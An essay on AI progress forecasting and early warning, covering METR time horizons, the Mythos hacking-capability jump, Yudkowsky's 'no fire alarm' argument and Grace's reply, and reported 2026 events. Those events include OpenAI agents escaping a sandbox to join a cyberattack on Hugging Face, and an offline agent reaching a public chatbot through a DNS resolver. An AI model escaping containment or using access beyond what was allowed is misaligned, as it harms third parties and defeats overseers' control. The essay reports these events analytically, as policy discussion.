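AI's hacking ability departed more clearly from its trend in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This was a capability jump, a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted, although a forecast based on the trend would have been off by only months.

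There is weaker evidence that Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organizations reported 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

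In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that AI progress took a single step up with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. When he includes the models that Anthropic had kept internal, he sees a general acceleration.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly programming problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job.

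Horizons doubled about every 196 days on average since 2019, but METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at the average rate since 2019.

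The acceleration is better established than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

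Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In December 2025, Patel described a similar gap, writing that models were getting more impressive as quickly as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as quickly as the sceptics predicted.

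### Forecasts that came due

The oldest forecasts of AGI expected it far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Chess programs had improved fairly steadily for decades by then, so the win came late but did not follow a burst of fast progress.

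Several recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November METR reported a time horizon of a work week, which is well above her first forecast but less than half of the second. She may have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

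Progress was also faster than one forecast of what AI can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models' time horizon without written reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

In most cases, different people made the two kinds of error. Simon and Newell expected machines to match people too soon, and Cotra underestimated how much a test result would improve in a year. The late-then-fast pattern appears only when their errors are combined.

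Greenblatt comes closest to having made both errors, expecting progress too early and then underestimating its speed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 managed a little over two. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. But eight hours had been a possibility rather than his central forecast, and the later figure measured speedup rather than horizon.

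In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff to superintelligence in 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. By June 2025 Kokotajlo had pushed his own median back a year, to 2028. By November 2026 he again expected superintelligence in 2027. Forecasters who lengthen their timelines after a slow stretch and shorten them after a fast one will often feel that AI was late and then sudden, even if the underlying trend changes much less than their forecasts do.

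## Will there be a warning that makes people act in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive should not rely on a clear sign to make them agree to act. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, expected plenty of signs but thought people would keep arguing about what they meant until AGI existed.

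Yudkowsky does not mention Dornbusch, and their arguments are similar only in that both describe a long period of visible trouble followed by very little time to react. Dornbusch's law describes when crises arrive and how fast they unfold, while Yudkowsky was asking what makes people feel free to act.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Among students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real students, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

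Somebody reported the smoke in 38 percent of the groups of three. If each person had acted independently, with a lone student's 75 percent chance of reporting it, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know it too. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway when an alarm rings, since nobody looks foolish for doing so.

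Embarrassment may not have been the whole problem in the experiment. A student who sees two people ignoring the smoke might reasonably conclude that it is harmless. Better evidence would help that student, whether or not anyone gave them permission to act.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AGI

Even the people who make a breakthrough often think it is far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Fermi had changed his mind well before then, but people outside his project had no way of knowing why. Yudkowsky argued that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else can infer little about the date from how hard the problem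 seems to them.

Yudkowsky also expected people to explain away whatever AI achieved. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought. People can likewise dispute how much any later achievement shows about AI and how much it shows about the task. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, owed its success to fairly general methods, but he said he could not tell whether that put AGI within ten years.

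Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers and got very different forecasts depending on how they worded the question. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds within 44 years. They asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, which is nearly the same thing, and the answer was 121 years. Researchers whose estimates depend so heavily on wording are unlikely to agree on how many years a new result should take off their forecasts.

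Yudkowsky suggested a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that they still give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, but that everyone else now gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting would then feel much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back.

His prediction has held up in one respect, since well-informed people still disagree by more than a decade about when full automation will arrive. He expected sceptics near the end to point out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation, and the disagreement persists even though AI can now do both. But he also thought it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived, and prominent researchers now openly predict superintelligence within a few years. Either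 AGI is close or opinion can shift further without an alarm than he expected.

### Acting without an alarm

Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published a long reply in 2021 called *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that people tend to be less cautious in front of others, but doubted that real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky described. People often ignore them. In one experiment, participants kept filling out their questionnaires while an alarm rang, and many assumed that someone would come and lead them out if they needed to leave. When an alarm does work, it may be because it gives nervous people an excuse to leave or an instruction to follow.

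People can gradually get an excuse to act and instructions on what to do. A respected scientist who speaks up makes it slightly easier for the next one to do so, as does a survey in which many experts admit they are worried. Grace noted that people acted on the ozone hole, climate change and early genetic engineering without any single moment at which worrying became acceptable. Evidence and discussion built up, and a few people risked embarrassment early on.

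If Dornbusch's law holds for AI, a late crisis helps Grace's case by giving gradual persuasion more time. But the law also hurts the case, because persuasion can take decades, as it has with climate change. If most of the danger comes in the final year, much of the persuading has to happen before the evidence is strong.

People can have evidence of a danger without knowing when it will strike, or without a shared signal that makes it acceptable to act. Dornbusch could show Salinas what had happened to Chile, but not when it would happen to Mexico. The devaluation of December 1994 gave investors a shared signal, but it made the crisis worse, because selling a currency helps to bring it down. A fire alarm doesn't have this problem, since people don't feed a fire by leaving the building. A shared alarm about AI could lead companies to slow down together, or it could convince each of them that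 it had better beat the others.

### An alarm that lasted days

*[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2022, in response to a single week of AI papers that included one on Google's language model PaLM. It warned of a more than 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the work on AI safety, to start a mass campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power. It also dismissed the risk of crying wolf, arguing that AI would visibly change society even if the worst had not happened three years later.

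Commenters objected that the post contained no plan. One feared that the movement would "spend our chips" for nothing, and another that frightened governments would pass hasty, badly aimed rules. Within days the writer apologized for a "rash and ill-conceived" post and withdrew the call for an alarm, but stood by the probability. The evidence had not changed, but the writer no longer believed that an alarm would produce a calm, coordinated effort, or that AI built this way would necessarily improve itself very fast. The three-to-seven-year window runs until April 2029, so the forecast is still open.

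In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expected plenty of notice before AI could learn on the job, because competition pushes companies to release new methods while they still work badly. That incentive has since weakened. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The first signs of AI learning on the job may therefore appear inside a company, where outsiders cannot see them.

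### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. Late that month it began a two-week pause in training (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it meant to release.

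OpenAI explained its actions on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the attack and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The largest training run the company had planned was still on hold.

The new safeguards failed about a month later. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI had meant to keep offline found it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

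OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to stop its own training, and by July it was reacting to an attack on another company, which was closer to a small disaster than to an ambiguous warning sign. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause. Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That may be true, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is safe or just unworried.

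The American government had intervened even earlier. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and the models returned on 1 July (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

It is unclear whether the government was responding to a warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the decision to security fears. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened but continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military use of its models. If the commentator is right, the episode shows only that a government can remove a model quickly when it wants to.

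The order affected more than one company. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. By early August the administration had reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An unpublished framework can restrain companies, but it does little to create common knowledge.

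So people did act in 2026, but for less than three weeks each time, and usually one company at a time. Some changes have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is closer to Grace's picture of gradual change than to a room full of people ignoring smoke. But the incidents did not produce the shared agreement to act that Yudkowsky said would be missing. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that it was not seeking to make any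 requirements mandatory.

### Getting ready without a date

OpenAI's first response to the attack took weeks. On 18 August, four weeks after the company discovered it, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. If a response takes longer than the warning and the event combined, people have to prepare before they know when the event will happen. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a law and AI institute, asked for government response capabilities to be "in place before the next major incident".

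Suppose a disaster has a steady 2 percent chance of happening each month (its hazard rate), and being ready would avoid a loss of 100. Readiness is then worth up to 2 a month, because 2 percent of 100 is 2. The chance that nothing happens for three years is 48 percent, and by then a government that paid the full 2 each month would have spent 72 without avoiding any loss. The spending would still have been reasonable, because the average wait for the disaster is 50 months. Over many such cases, the government would spend about 100 for each loss of 100 it avoided, and if readiness cost less than 2 a month, it would save more than it spent.

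Waiting for a warning saves money only if the preparations are quick. If they take six months, the disaster has an 11 percent chance of striking before they are finished, even if work starts today. A warning that comes two months ahead would be too late. It is sensible to do slow work, such as passing laws or rebuilding computer systems, early and leave the quick steps for later.

In practice nobody knows the monthly risk. Suppose an official thinks 2 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely, which makes readiness worth 1.25 a month. After three quiet years, the official should think the lower figure is more likely, but readiness is still worth about 1.05 a month, so there is reason to spend a little less on it but little reason to stop.

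Expensive measures require a higher risk to justify them. If a complete halt to training costs 10 a month, it is worthwhile only when the monthly risk is above 10 percent, and only if the halt prevents the disaster instead of postponing it. A warning is most useful for these measures because it can show that the risk has risen. Monitoring is easier to justify all the time, although it takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new system uses about 20 percent as much as the model activity it monitors.

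Early warnings can also reduce trust in later ones. If the risk is 2 percent a month, a warning that the disaster will come within a year has a 78 percent chance of being wrong. If each failed warning halves the number of people who will act on the next one, only an eighth of the audience will still act after three years of failed warnings, even though the danger in the fourth year is as high as it was in the first. The 2022 post underestimated this problem. An event forecast at "more than 30 percent" may well be more likely not to happen, and the public will remember the alarm better than the percentage.

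A forecaster can lose less trust by stating the monthly risk and asking for preparations that are worth making even if nothing happens. Patel did something similar in 2025. He thought it plausible that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would appear by 2028, and although his central forecast was later, he wrote that preparing for one still made "a lot of sense". Such a forecast is hard to check, though. One quiet year is only weak evidence against a 2 percent monthly risk, so a forecaster who badly overstates the danger can go uncorrected for a long time.
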